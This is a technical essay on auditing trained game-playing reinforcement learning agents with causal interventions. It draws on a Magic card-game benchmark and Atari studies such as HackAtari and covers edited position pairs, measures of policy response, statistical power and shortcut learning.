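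For an auditor, this makes human play a poor standard for how often a player should mix its moves. A trained policy may also be noisy, since the PPO agents in the Magic benchmark receive a small bonus for keeping their action probabilities spread out. Some of any own-payoff effect in such an agent could come from this noise rather than from a failure to learn how the game works.

### Changes before and after the choice of policy

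In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) classify interventions by whether the players know about them when choosing their policies. Players know about a pre-policy intervention and can choose new policies in response. A post-policy intervention comes after they have chosen, so their policies stay the same. This distinction does not depend on the order of moves within the game.

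Their example is a worker who can go to university before applying to a firm. The firm sees the worker's education but not whether the worker is lazy. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one, with both types equally common. Suppose a rule forces every worker to attend university, and the firm doesn't know about it. The worker's average payoff is then −1.5 if the firm's existing policy rejects graduates and 3.5 if it hires them. If the firm knows about the rule before setting its policy, it can take into account that a degree no longer distinguishes the two types. Its best policy on the stated payoffs is then to hire everybody, which gives the worker an average of 3.5.

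Testing a frozen agent, whose network no longer changes, is a post-policy intervention. The agent can see its new life total, because that is part of the position, but it cannot change its policy in response. Response incentives are also defined by intervening after an optimal policy has been chosen. Retraining the agent in a modified game would be a pre-policy intervention.

The matching pennies result applies when both players know the new payoff and have adapted to it. If an agent trained only at X = 1 and has no input for the payoff, it cannot respond to X = 9 in a frozen test, so a result of zero would not measure how well it understands the game. The test becomes meaningful if a display shows X to both players and they have trained with many values. Row's equilibrium policy is then to play heads half the time whatever X is, and Column's is to play heads with probability 1/(1 + X).

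An intervention can also be visible to only some players. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extend the theory to this case, with fully pre-policy and fully post-policy interventions at the two extremes. In one of their examples, two prisoners, Alice and Bob, normally serve one year each if both cooperate and two years each if both defect. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five years. The game's designer then lets both go free for mutual cooperation but tells only Alice. Bob still defects. If Alice chooses at random between her two possible equilibrium moves, the pair serve a combined 4.5 years on average instead of 4, even though the change only improved the payoffs. An auditor who changes something that one player cannot see may create the same kind of mismatch, and should not blame the agent for failing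 to react.

An auditor can't specify the expected response to a variable without naming the opponent. The opponents in the Magic benchmark are fixed, so the right standard is the best reply to those opponents. For an agent that learned by playing against copies of itself, the standard is closer to an equilibrium, and the expected response can be zero even for a variable that makes one move much more rewarding.

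### Causal model, simulator or expert

An auditor can work out the best move from the causal model, from play in the simulator or from the judgement of strong players.

The causal model is the source that takes the least effort to use, and it gives a reason for each prediction, but any mistakes in its equations carry over into the predictions. For example, an auditor who took the Magic formula literally would pass an agent that ignores its own life total, as explained above.

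With a simulator, the auditor can find the better move without a formula for winning. The auditor forces each candidate move in both the original position and the edited one, plays many games to the end, and checks whether the better move changes. With two candidate moves, this takes twice as many games as the earlier check of the causal model. One position takes about an hour and a quarter, and 100 positions take more than five days.

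The choice of player for the rest of each simulated game also affects the answer. If the audited agent plays on and never blocks, holding back a creature will appear useless, and the auditor will miss the fault they were looking for. A stronger player should take over after the forced move. For the benchmark's Mono-Red deck, this could be the hand-written script, which wins 78% of its games, compared with 68% for PPO. The script would be a bad choice for Azorius Control because it wins about 12% of its games with that deck, the same as random play. A search program that looks several moves ahead for both players avoids relying on a weak script, but it must not use the opponent's real hand, or it will recommend moves that the agent had no way of finding.

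Expert judgement is most useful for deciding which positions a prediction covers. For example, the benchmark's control script has a defensive threshold of 8 life, while the aggressive script has none. This fits the usual advice that a control player should protect its life total and an aggressive player should keep attacking. But the control script's poor results give no particular reason to trust the number 8. Experts may also be thinking of typical boards instead of the unusual ones an intervention creates.

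I would give the simulator the last word where its games are affordable and the players in it are competent, and use the causal model and the experts to decide what to simulate. If the sources disagree about the direction of a response, the auditor should leave that position out before testing the agent. (Some tests avoid the problem by making the game easier, so that any good player should still win.)

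### Fixing the prediction before the test

Almost any response to low life has a plausible explanation in Magic. An agent that attacks less could be protecting itself, and one that attacks more could be trying to win before it dies. Each is correct in some positions. An auditor who chooses the explanation after seeing the result can therefore pass almost any agent, so the auditor has to decide whether the agent should attack more or less before seeing what it does.

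The minimum size matters because an auditor can read a network's action probabilities exactly, and so can detect responses that are far too small to help, such as a fall in attack probability from 0.50 to 0.49. In the earlier example, attacking at 3 life won 10% of games and holding back won 30%, so an agent that attacks with probability p in that position loses 20p percentage points. If the auditor will accept a loss of two points, the agent may attack at most 10% of the time. An agent that attacked half the time at 18 life must then lower its attack probability by at least 0.4. The auditor should state the final level as well as the drop, since an agent could reduce its attack probability from 0.9 to 0.5 and still lose ten points.

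Auditors can most easily deceive themselves when choosing which positions to include. Suppose an agent reacts at random and moves in the expected direction in 20 of 40 positions. If the auditor then finds reasons to exclude 15 of the failures, the reported success rate rises to 20 out of 25, or 80%. Many of those reasons may sound good, because Magic positions often involve special circumstances. The remedy is to write down the exclusion rules in advance and apply them to successes and failures alike.

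da Costa Cunha and colleagues fix groups of statistical comparisons in advance and correct for the number of tests in each group. These comparisons concern win rates, so an auditor of the policy would still have to register predictions about moves. Two of them might read as follows.

| | Danger of dying | Winning spell in hand |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | The opponent can deal 3 to 10 damage next turn unless the agent keeps its last blocker back; the agent cannot win this turn; simulation favours attacking at 18 life and holding back at 3 | The opponent is at 3 life with no mana available; the agent can cast Lightning Strike |
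| Change | Own life from 18 to 3, everything else the same | Own life from 18 to 3, everything else the same |
| Expected response | Probability of attacking with the last blocker falls by at least 0.4, to 0.1 or less | Probability of winning this turn changes by less than 0.02 and stays above 0.95 |
| Opponent | The benchmark's fixed opponents | Any |

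## Changing one variable and measuring the policy's response

After recording the predictions, the auditor compares the frozen policy's action probabilities in pairs of positions. Each pair consists of a position from a recorded game and a copy in which the auditor has changed one variable, for example by lowering the agent's life total from 18 to 3.

### Building a pair of positions

The auditor needs positions that meet the prediction's conditions and in which the agent still has the decision to make. For the prediction about the danger of dying, that is the start of combat, before the agent has committed its last blocker. Tosch (2020), in *System Design for Digital Experimentation and Explanation Generation*, illustrates the problem with choosing a later moment using Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. If the ball is about to land on the middle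 of the paddle, the agent will hit it whatever it does. Moving the ball at that point can make the agent miss, but the miss reflects the game's physics, not the agent's choices. Tosch's program for finding explanations therefore first edits the game one step before the event, then doubles that distance each time it finds nothing.

The auditor then copies the position and changes the variable in the copy, keeping the same hidden cards and random seed so that later shuffles are the same in both versions. Déletang and colleagues base their method on a simulator in which a fixed seed determines the whole game, so an analyst can rewind to any point, change one thing and continue the game as a new branch.

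To change a composite variable, an auditor must choose which of its components to alter. For the distance between ball and paddle, Tosch picks at random which of the two to place first, then computes where the other must go. An auditor who wants to change the life buffer could likewise pick at random which player's total to set first, and should record the choice.

The rules of the game have to allow the edited position. In Tosch's definition, an edit is valid if it changes something and the game program accepts the result. This test guards against crashes but little else. A Magic program might well accept a position with nine copies of Lightning Strike in view, although the benchmark's Mono-Red deck contains eight. Editing pictures makes such errors more likely. Olson, Neal and colleagues trained a network to redraw a game's screen so that the agent would choose a different action (*Counterfactual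 States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, 2019). They note that replacing regions of the screen easily breaks the rules, and even their own method produced a Seaquest screen with two submarines, although the player steers only one.

The position should also be reachable through legal play. Almost no deck can deal 15 damage by the second turn, so an auditor learns little from bad play at 3 life on turn two. But the agent need not reach the position often by itself. Player B in the invented game seldom had a strong board and a low life total together, and those were the positions that exposed its shortcut. Tosch conjectures that an analyst can identify some causal effects only by creating states that ordinary play does not produce. However, a bad move in a very odd position may be due to the oddness rather than to a shortcut. Games between other players can help the auditor judge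 how odd a position is, since a combination that is rare for this agent may be common for someone else.

Finally, the auditor should let the program recompute the position and check that the edit is still there. Tosch points out that if a game calculates a ball's direction from its velocity, an edit to the direction alone disappears at the next step. The same can happen to a creature's power in Magic. Monastery Swiftspear, a creature in the Mono-Red deck, has power 1 and gains 1 for the rest of the turn whenever its owner casts a noncreature spell. A program that recalculates the total from these parts will discard an edit to it. Tosch suggests comparing the original and the edited copy again after one step. If the difference has shrunk, the game has overwritten part of the edit, and if it has grown, the edit has spread to other variables.

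### Measuring the response

Let s_i be the original position in pair i, s_i′ the edited one, and C a class of actions, such as all the ways of casting a creature. The response in that pair and the mean response over n pairs are

$$\Delta_i=\sum_{a\in C}\big(\pi(a\mid s_i')-\pi(a\mid s_i)\big),\qquad \bar\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i .$$

The sum over a class is necessary because the Magic benchmark numbers its actions by location, so casting Lightning Strike from the first place in the hand and casting it from the third are the same move but different actions. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues provide ten actions for casting an instant, one for each place in the hand, and sixty for choosing an attacker.

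The mean response covers only the class that the auditor thought of. Total variation distance measures how much the whole set of probabilities has moved:

$$\mathrm{TV}_i=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{a}\big|\pi(a\mid s_i')-\pi(a\mid s_i)\big| .$$

It runs from 0, when nothing has changed, to 1, when the two positions have no likely action in common. It also equals the largest change in probability that any class of actions could show. In this invented example, the agent is in its main phase, when it can cast spells:

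| Action | Probability at 18 life | Probability at 3 life |
|---|---|---|
| Cast a creature | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Cast a removal spell | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Play a land | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pass | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The probability of casting a creature falls by 0.30, and the total variation distance is also 0.30. If the auditor had chosen "cast any spell" as the class, the response would have been zero, even though the agent changed its plan. The total variation distance also counts a shift between two identical cards in hand as a change, so the auditor should merge equivalent actions before computing it.

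Attacks take more work to measure because the agent in the benchmark marks its attackers one at a time, over several decisions. Suppose it marks creature X first with probability 0.3, marks creature Y first with probability 0.5, and otherwise ends the step. After marking Y, it marks X with probability 0.4. The total probability that X attacks is then 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, which is higher than the 0.3 from the first decision alone. With many creatures, the auditor can estimate attack probabilities by playing out the combat step repeatedly from each position and counting the attacks.

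The auditor also has to know how the agent chooses actions from its probabilities. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues evaluate their agents in deterministic games, which usually means that the agent always takes its most probable action. For such an agent, a fall in attack probability from 0.95 to 0.55 doesn't change the move, but a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 does. The useful measure is then the share of positions in which the most probable action changes.

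An auditor who can watch the agent play but can't see its probabilities can still count how often it does something. *Fig* (2026) describes a tool that does this for text games. The tool designs changes to the game's rules, the opponent or the players' briefing, each with an expected effect, and reports how often a behaviour occurs with and without the change. Counting is less precise than reading the probabilities directly. With 100 plays of each version and rates near 60%, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

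Opposite responses can cancel out in the mean. If lowering the life total reduces the attack probability by 0.4 in 100 positions and raises it by 0.4 in another 100, the mean response is zero, the same as for an agent that ignores its life total. If attacking and holding back are the only options, the average total variation distance is 0.4, so the auditor can see that the agent reacts, but not whether it reacts correctly. To determine that, the auditor must check the positions where the agent should protect itself separately from those where it should race to win.

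Tosch's software for testing agents lets the tester set a condition either on every trial or on the trials as a whole, such as clearing at least half the bricks in 90% of games. The second kind suits a policy audit because nearly every network responds a little to any change in its input. The auditor can report the share of positions in which the policy responds in the right direction and by at least the required amount.

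Changing one variable at a time can also miss a response that depends on a second variable. A low life total may affect the policy only when the opponent has creatures ready to attack. The auditor can repeat the change with and without those creatures and compare the responses. If the attack probability falls by 0.5 with the creatures and not at all without them, the average fall of 0.25 does not describe either case.

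### Distortion, semantics-preserving and fat-hand changes

An edit may change too little or too much. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) distinguishes three classes of edit by what they alter. It tests claims about agents that play Atari games from screen pixels, but the classes also apply to a card game if we replace the pixels with the list of numbers that the network receives.

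| Class | Network's input | Game state | Concepts of interest | Magic example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changes | Same | Same | Write 3 over the agent's life total in the input while the game still has it at 18 |
| Semantics-preserving | Changes | Changes | Same | Swap the places of two cards in the agent's hand |
| Fat-hand | Changes | Changes | Change by accident | Bring the agent from 18 life to 3 by having the opponent cast five Lightning Strikes |

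A distortion may give the network an input that the game could never produce, and Atrey and colleagues warn that the network's output may then have no clear meaning. In Magic, the damage could be slight if the life total appears in only one of the input's 3,077 numbers, because a proper edit would then produce the same input. But if another number depends on life, the two will contradict each other. When play continues, the next input will also show the original life total of 18 again, because the game itself has not changed. It is safer to edit the game and let the program produce the input, as Atrey and colleagues do.

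Semantics-preserving changes are useful as a control. The order of the cards in hand doesn't affect how they should be played, so a good policy should make the same moves after two cards are swapped, allowing for the new action numbers. The benchmark's agents may not, because they use an ordinary network with two hidden layers, which isn't constrained to treat all positions in the hand alike. If swapping two cards shifts the action probabilities by 0.05 on average, a shift of 0.05 after changing the life total is weak evidence that the policy responds to life total.

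The five Lightning Strikes lower the agent's life, but they also move five cards from the opponent's hand or deck to its graveyard, so the opponent has fewer left to finish the game with. If the agent attacks more afterwards, it may be reacting to the missing cards. The Strikes are therefore a fat-hand change, a term from the literature on causal models for a treatment that unintentionally alters other relevant parts of the system.

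A change is fat-handed if it alters something the auditor meant to hold fixed. Editing the life total directly leaves the board, hands and graveyards unchanged. Adding a creature is fine for testing how the agent reacts to a new creature, but it is fat-handed for testing board pressure alone, because it also raises card advantage and gives the agent another blocker. The auditor should list the quantities that must stay fixed and have a program compare them in every pair of original and edited states.

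### Legal actions, memory and hidden cards

Some edits change the moves that are available. The Magic benchmark has 478 actions, of which only 2 to 15 are typically legal at once. The network computes a score z for every action, and a mask removes the illegal ones before the scores become probabilities:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_{b\ \text{legal}}e^{z_b}} .$$

Suppose that the agent casts a removal spell with probability 0.4, casts a creature with probability 0.3 and passes with probability 0.3. The auditor replaces the removal spell with a card that the agent cannot cast this turn. Even if the agent's scores for the other two actions stay the same, the probability of casting the creature rises to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. This increase comes from the loss of an option, but it looks like a stronger preference for the creature. The auditor can avoid this error by comparing probabilities only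 among the actions that are legal in both positions. Casting the creature has half of that total both before and after the edit, so the measured response is zero.

Agents that carry information from one turn to the next are harder to test this way. Such an agent may remember having 18 life a moment ago and now see 3, with no attack in between, so its next move could be a reaction to the contradiction. Atrey and colleagues warn that their method would not work well for repeated changes to such agents, because the agents can memorise what happened. The auditor should at least restore the agent's saved memory before each query, so that earlier tests do not affect later ones.

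A more thorough remedy is to give the agent a history consistent with the edited life total. The auditor can go back several turns, lower the life total gradually through attacks the agent sees, and compare the agent's response with its response to the sudden edit. This may become a fat-hand intervention, one that also changes other variables, because more attacks lead to different blocks and losses. If the two responses are similar, neither the contradictory history nor the extra changes can explain much of them. The benchmark's own agents have no memory layer, so the auditor can edit their positions directly.

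Hidden cards matter less for a single query, because the policy cannot see them. They matter more when the auditor plays on from the position, either to count attacks over several decisions or to find out which move is better. The hidden cards then have to agree with what the agent has seen. For example, the benchmark's Dimir deck contains Duress, a spell that makes the opponent reveal its hand. If the agent cast Duress last turn and saw a removal spell that the opponent still holds, a fresh deal of the opponent's hand must include that spell.

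What the opponent chose not to do is also evidence. Suppose that 30% of possible hands contain a counterspell, and that an opponent who holds one lets the agent's best creature through only 20% of the time. After the opponent has let the creature through, the chance that it holds a counterspell is

$$\frac{0.3\times0.2}{0.3\times0.2+0.7\times1}\approx 8\% .$$

An auditor who deals the hidden cards at random will give the opponent a counterspell in 30% of games and make attacking look more dangerous than it is. Keeping the original hidden cards in both copies avoids an outright contradiction, but any single hand may be unusual, so the auditor still has to average over many positions or many weighted deals to judge the moves.

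### The floor-memory experiment

An agent without a memory layer can still store information in its surroundings. Déletang and colleagues tested for this in a small T-shaped maze. At the start of a wide corridor, the agent passes a floor tile of grass or sand. Grass means the reward is at the left end of the crossbar, and sand means it is at the right. The agent can see only one tile around its body, so the cue is out of sight by the time it has to turn.

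Déletang and colleagues trained two agents, one with a memory layer and one with no internal memory. Both solved the maze almost every time. The agent without memory could have done this by walking along the left wall after seeing grass and the right wall after seeing sand, then using its position to decide where to turn. But the agent with memory also kept to the side of the reward, because that was the most direct route, so the two agents' ordinary play looked the same.

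The causal model has three variables: the floor cue F, the agent's position P midway along the corridor, and the end T where it finishes. The cue influences the position, and the position may influence the end. The question is whether F also has a direct arrow to T, which would mean that the agent still has the cue's information after its position has changed. The two routes are impossible to separate in ordinary play because grass almost always goes with the left side and sand with the right.

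After three steps, the experimenters pushed the agent to the opposite wall and let it continue. They decided at random whether to push, and estimated the probabilities from 1,000 games for each case.

| Probability of finishing at the correct end | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Grass, no push | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Sand, no push | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| Grass, pushed to the right | 0.996 | 0.107 |
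| Sand, pushed to the left | 0.996 | 0.004 |

The agent with memory crossed back and found the reward, while the other usually carried on to the wrong end. The size of the failure is informative. An agent that the push had merely confused might have finished at either end about equally often. This one nearly always finished on the side where the push had left it, as it should if it used the wall as its memory. (The figure of 0.996 may even stand for a perfect record. Déletang and colleagues start their estimates from a flat prior, which has the effect of adding one imaginary game for each outcome. If there were about 250 games of each kind, 250 successes would give 251/252, or 0.996.)

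The experiment was an easy case because its designers knew from the start that one agent could not remember the cue internally, and they had only one possible external store to test, the nearest wall. A Magic game has many more places to store information, such as the cards in the graveyard or the choice of which lands to leave unused. An auditor has to guess which of these matters before choosing what to change.

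### How many positions to test

Suppose that, in an invented audit, the causal model and simulations predict that lowering the life total from 18 to 3 will reduce the attack probability by at least 0.10 on average. The auditor tests 200 pairs of positions. The mean attack probability is 0.62 at 18 life and 0.60 at 3 life, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error is 0.15/√200 ≈ 0.011, so the 95% interval for the mean fall is

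$$0.02\pm1.96\times0.011,\quad\text{or about } 0.00 \text{ to } 0.04 .$$

The agent failed this prediction because the whole interval lies below 0.10. Reporting only that the response was not statistically significant would be wrong, since a test too small to show whether the agent passes could give the same result. With ten positions and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would run from about −0.09 to 0.13, and the agent might have no response or an adequate one. With 800 positions, the interval would run from 0.01 to 0.03, so the response would be statistically significant but the agent would still fail.

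Testing the same positions at both 18 and 3 life makes the interval much narrower, because attack probabilities vary widely between positions, perhaps with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the auditor had used a different set of 200 positions for each life total, the standard error would have been 0.03, nearly three times as large.

The agent may still respond to its life total in some positions, even though it fails on average. If the differences follow a bell curve, the attack probability falls by more than 0.10 in about 30% of the positions and rises by more than 0.10 in about 21%. An auditor should look for what separates these two groups and test any explanation on new positions.

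These calculations assume that the positions are independent. Positions from the same game often share the same creatures and cards in hand, so the agent is likely to respond to them similarly. Suppose the 200 positions come from 20 games, ten from each, and the responses within a game have a correlation of 0.3. The positions then carry about as much information as 54 independent ones, and the interval widens to between −0.02 and 0.06. Taking one position from each game avoids the problem.

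### One agent or a training method

Sampling more positions makes a claim about one frozen agent more precise, but it cannot support a claim about the training method, such as "PPO produces players that ignore their life total". Another training run might produce an agent that responds well. For a claim about the method, each run counts as one observation, however many positions the auditor tests within it, so two runs with 10,000 positions each give only two observations.

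Suppose an auditor wants to know whether one training method produces a stronger response to life than another. The auditor trains an agent with each method from the same seed, takes the difference between their mean responses, and repeats this for n seeds. If the methods are equally good, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. There are 2^n possible patterns of signs, and the most extreme results are those in which all the differences point the same way. Two patterns fit that description, one for each direction, so an exact two-sided test cannot give a p-value below

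$$p_{\min}=\frac{2}{2^{n}} .$$

With two runs of each method, the smallest possible p-value is 0.5. With seven, it is 2/128, or about 0.016. This would pass the usual 0.05 threshold if the auditor were making only one comparison.

Audits usually involve more than one comparison. The protocol of da Costa Cunha and colleagues calls for seven paired runs on each of five decks, with Holm's correction for multiple tests. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5 = 0.01, the next smallest with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first failure. An exact test on seven pairs cannot give a p-value below about 0.016, so none of the five comparisons can be significant, even if every run on every deck favours the same method. Eight pairs per deck would make significance possible, because the smallest possible p-value would be 2/256, or about 0.008. Comparing two methods on five decks would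 then require 80 training runs. At the benchmark's reported speed, these would take about 320 hours on one graphics card, even with only a million steps each.

The published comparisons of win rates between PPO and the benchmark's causal agent use two paired runs, so the same limit applies. The results table still gives a p-value of 0.0001 for three of the five decks. These values come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed runs. If both runs favour the same agent, every new sample does too, and the p-value drops to about the smallest that 10,000 samples can produce. If the runs disagree, about a quarter of the samples contain only the run that goes against the average, and doubling this for a two-sided test gives a p-value of roughly 0.5. The other two decks have a p-value of 0.4881, which fits this explanation. The value 0.0001 therefore reflects the number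 of bootstrap samples and is little evidence of what a third run would show. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues call these p-values exploratory.

A t-test can give a p-value below the exact test's limit because it assumes that the differences between runs follow a normal distribution. Two runs are too few to check that assumption, and the mean difference would have to be about 64 times its standard error to reach a p-value of 0.01. The t-test is more practical with seven runs, but its result still depends on the assumption.

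To test whether a method reliably produces sound agents, an auditor can also count how many of its runs pass the audit. Seven passes in seven runs would not be conclusive, because a method that produces a sound agent only 65% of the time would get that result about once in 20 attempts.

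## What intervention tests have found in trained players

The best-documented shortcut in a game-playing agent comes from Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles until one scores 21 points. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found it by building an agent whose decisions people can read. One program lists the on-screen objects with their positions, sizes and colours, and fixed formulas compute relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A small neural network then learns, using PPO, to choose actions based on these properties and relations. After training, another program converts the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about named quantities that leads to an action.

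In a skiing game, the tree based turning right on the left-hand flag being more than 15 pixels away, which is sensible. In Pong, it compared the heights of the agent's and opponent's paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 0.99. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may have made the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

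Delfosse and colleagues then tested the agents in two altered versions of the game. In one, the opponent played as usual but was invisible. In the other, it stood still after returning the ball. When they hid the opponent, the readable agents and ordinary deep networks both fell to about the level of random play. Nothing had looked wrong with the ordinary networks before this test. Heat maps of the parts of the screen that most influenced their moves had highlighted the ball and both paddles.

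The version with the motionless opponent is the better test. A screen with only one paddle never occurs in training, so a network might fail on it only because it is unfamiliar. A motionless opponent is visible in an ordinary place, and only its connection with the ball has changed. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for this version, measured as the agent's points minus the opponent's. Its PPO agents averaged 16.0 in the ordinary game and −12.6 against the motionless opponent, while random play scored −20.1. Agents trained against the motionless opponent from the start reached 18.1, so the altered game was no harder to win.

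To repair the readable agent, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent's paddle from its list of objects. The resulting agent played well in ordinary Pong, which shows that an agent can win without seeing its opponent. It wins by hitting steep shots that the opponent has trouble reaching. The agent also played well with the opponent hidden, but this result adds nothing to the first, because hiding an object that the agent never receives does not change its input.

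The same repair would not work for player B in the invented card game. Player B judged its danger from the creatures on the table and ignored its life total, but any good player needs to see the creatures for other reasons. The designer would instead have to add training games that combine a strong board with a low life total.

### Simplified Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) looked for similar faults across many games using HackAtari, which by then offered more than 224 variations of over 33 Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari overwrites values in the game's memory during play. For the motionless opponent in Pong, it writes the opponent's previous height back into memory whenever the ball is moving towards the agent.

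An intervention has to edit a value that the game doesn't recalculate. Delfosse and colleagues found when they built the first version of HackAtari that Pong stores the opponent's height in two memory cells but recalculates one of them at every step, so a change to that cell disappears. Tosch described the same problem with editing a ball's direction when the game computes it from the velocity.

Most of the variations make a game easier. An agent may do worse in a harder game only because of the extra difficulty, so Blüml and colleagues looked for changes that would leave human scores the same or raise them. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, one variation stops all the cars. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs to rescue her joey, one variation removes the monkeys and coconuts that can kill her.

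One study tested agents trained with five methods on 17 games with about 30 variations. DQN, C51 and i-DQN learn a value for each action, while PPO and IMPALA train a policy directly. IMPALA also has a more complex network. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games and received no further training. Every kind of agent did significantly worse on the variations as a whole, although IMPALA's average remained above that of expert human players.

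For the human comparison, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people online and assigned each one of 15 games. Participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes to set a baseline, and then played one variation for 15 minutes. Average scores rose in 13 games, by a large amount in 11 of them. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player but increases the reward for a robbery. They fell more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation changes the maze. IMPALA lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games, and the other methods lost even more.

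Blüml and colleagues chose these 15 variations because most agents did worse on them and people seemed likely to do at least as well. The figure of 10 out of 15 is therefore not an estimate of how often an agent will fail when a game becomes easier. The comparison also favours the human players. They always played the variation last, after 25 to 30 minutes of practice, and they could learn from their mistakes while playing it, whereas the agents' networks were frozen.

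Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of objects instead of the screen's pixels. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, but most gameplay changes still caused large losses. The agents with readable decision trees did best, losing less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. The gameplay results matter more for card games, because an agent that receives life totals and creature powers as numbers cannot be misled by a card's colour but can still learn the wrong rule from those numbers.

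### Poor adaptation or a wrong reason

A lower score shows that the agent could not cope with the change, but not that it had been choosing its moves for the wrong reasons. It may have had good reasons that applied only to the original game. Testing on easier games rules out extra difficulty as an explanation, but an easier game can still be unfamiliar.

In the first HackAtari study, a drop in score can mean quite different things. Delfosse and colleagues trained some PPO agents on the original games and others on the altered ones. The human scores are averages over at least three people.

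| Game and change | PPO, original game | Same agents, altered game | PPO trained on altered game | People, original game | People, altered game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, motionless opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks stand still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
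| Boxing, only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |

In Kangaroo, the agents' score fell from 1,838 to 0 when the monkeys were removed. Agents in this game tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, because this earns more points than climbing to the joey, so the change took away their source of points. Even agents trained without monkeys scored nothing, because they never found the way to the top. The test shows that the original agents had not learned to rescue the joey, but it doesn't show that they misread the positions they were in. Punching monkeys was a reasonable thing to learn, given how the game awards points.

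In Frostbite, the player jumps between floating ice blocks. When the blocks stood still, the agents' score fell only from 313 to 265, but agents trained with motionless blocks scored 991. The original agents mainly failed to take advantage of an easier game. An agent that has learned to time its jumps has had no reason to try anything else. In Boxing, people also did worse with one arm, so that change did not simplify the game.

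Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence for the objection in *JAXtari*, for which they rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch. They aimed to reproduce the originals' behaviour and learning difficulty, but did not expect agents trained on one version to be able to play the other. In their experience, minor differences in the program or its random number generation are enough to stop agents from transferring. If an agent can fail when nothing of strategic importance has changed, its failure after a strategic change needs to be compared with its performance after a non-strategic one.

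An intervention can be compared with a similar change to something that should not matter. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such a test in Breakout, where the agent has to destroy a wall of bricks with a ball. The test recolours either the bricks or the score display and border above them, changing about the same number of pixels each time. If an agent did equally badly in both cases, its failure with the recoloured bricks would be weak evidence of how it uses bricks.

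A more informative approach is to predict which mistake the agent will make. An agent that follows the opponent's paddle should go wherever that paddle is, whereas an agent that is merely confused has no reason to. Suppose an auditor puts the agent's paddle in the middle of the screen, sets the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle separately, and finds these invented probabilities of moving up:

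| | Opponent's paddle high | Opponent's paddle low |
|---|---|---|
| Ball high | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Ball low | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Raising the ball increases the probability by 0.05, and raising the opponent's paddle increases it by 0.75. Ordinary play would supply only the top left and bottom right cells, where a ball-follower and a paddle-follower would both pass, so the other two cells are needed to distinguish them. The push in the floor-memory experiment served the same purpose.

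By this standard, the evidence that an agent acts for a wrong reason is strongest for the readable Pong agent, because the quantity it uses is visible in its tree and tests in altered games confirm that it depends on that quantity. For ordinary deep networks in Pong, the evidence is good but less direct. The average losses across many games show that agents depend on details that people can do without, but not which details those are or whether the agent's strategy was at fault.

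### Results from 2026

In 2026, two groups continued this work with new agents and new ways of changing the games. HackAtari can change only what a game keeps in memory. It can stop monkeys from appearing in Kangaroo but cannot move the ladders, because their positions are fixed in the program. Delfosse and colleagues removed this limit by rewriting the games so that testers can change the rules, layout or rewards. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the rewritten games and tested them on altered versions without further training. The agents again usually did worse and rarely did better. In Kangaroo and Bank Heist, they also learned the same shortcuts as agents trained on the originals, which suggests that the shortcuts come from the design of the games rather than from quirks of the original software.

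Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether the form of the input affects how well an agent copes with changes to a game. Agents that receive a list of objects usually get each object's position on the screen. They instead gave the position relative to an important object, in most cases the player, so an object five pixels to the player's right has the same relative position wherever the two are on the screen. They trained agents on 13 games with five seeds each and tested them on HackAtari variations and on two further changes, which were available for some of the games. One moved the whole scene across the screen, and the other shuffled the order of the objects in the list.

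The table gives the share of performance lost. A transformer is a type of network that can treat its input as an unordered set.

| Agent | HackAtari variations | Scene moved | List shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO from pixels | 7% | 88% | Not applicable |
| Ordinary network, screen positions | 62% | 44% | 85–93% |
| Ordinary network, relative positions | 7% | 5% | 85–93% |
| Transformer, screen positions | 30% | 50% | About 0% |
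| Transformer, relative positions | 4% | About 1% | About 0% |

Some of these results follow from the agents' design. An agent that receives only relative positions cannot respond when the whole scene moves, because those positions stay the same. Removing the opponent from the Pong agent's input provides the same kind of guarantee. The HackAtari results are more informative because many of the variations change more than the scene's position.

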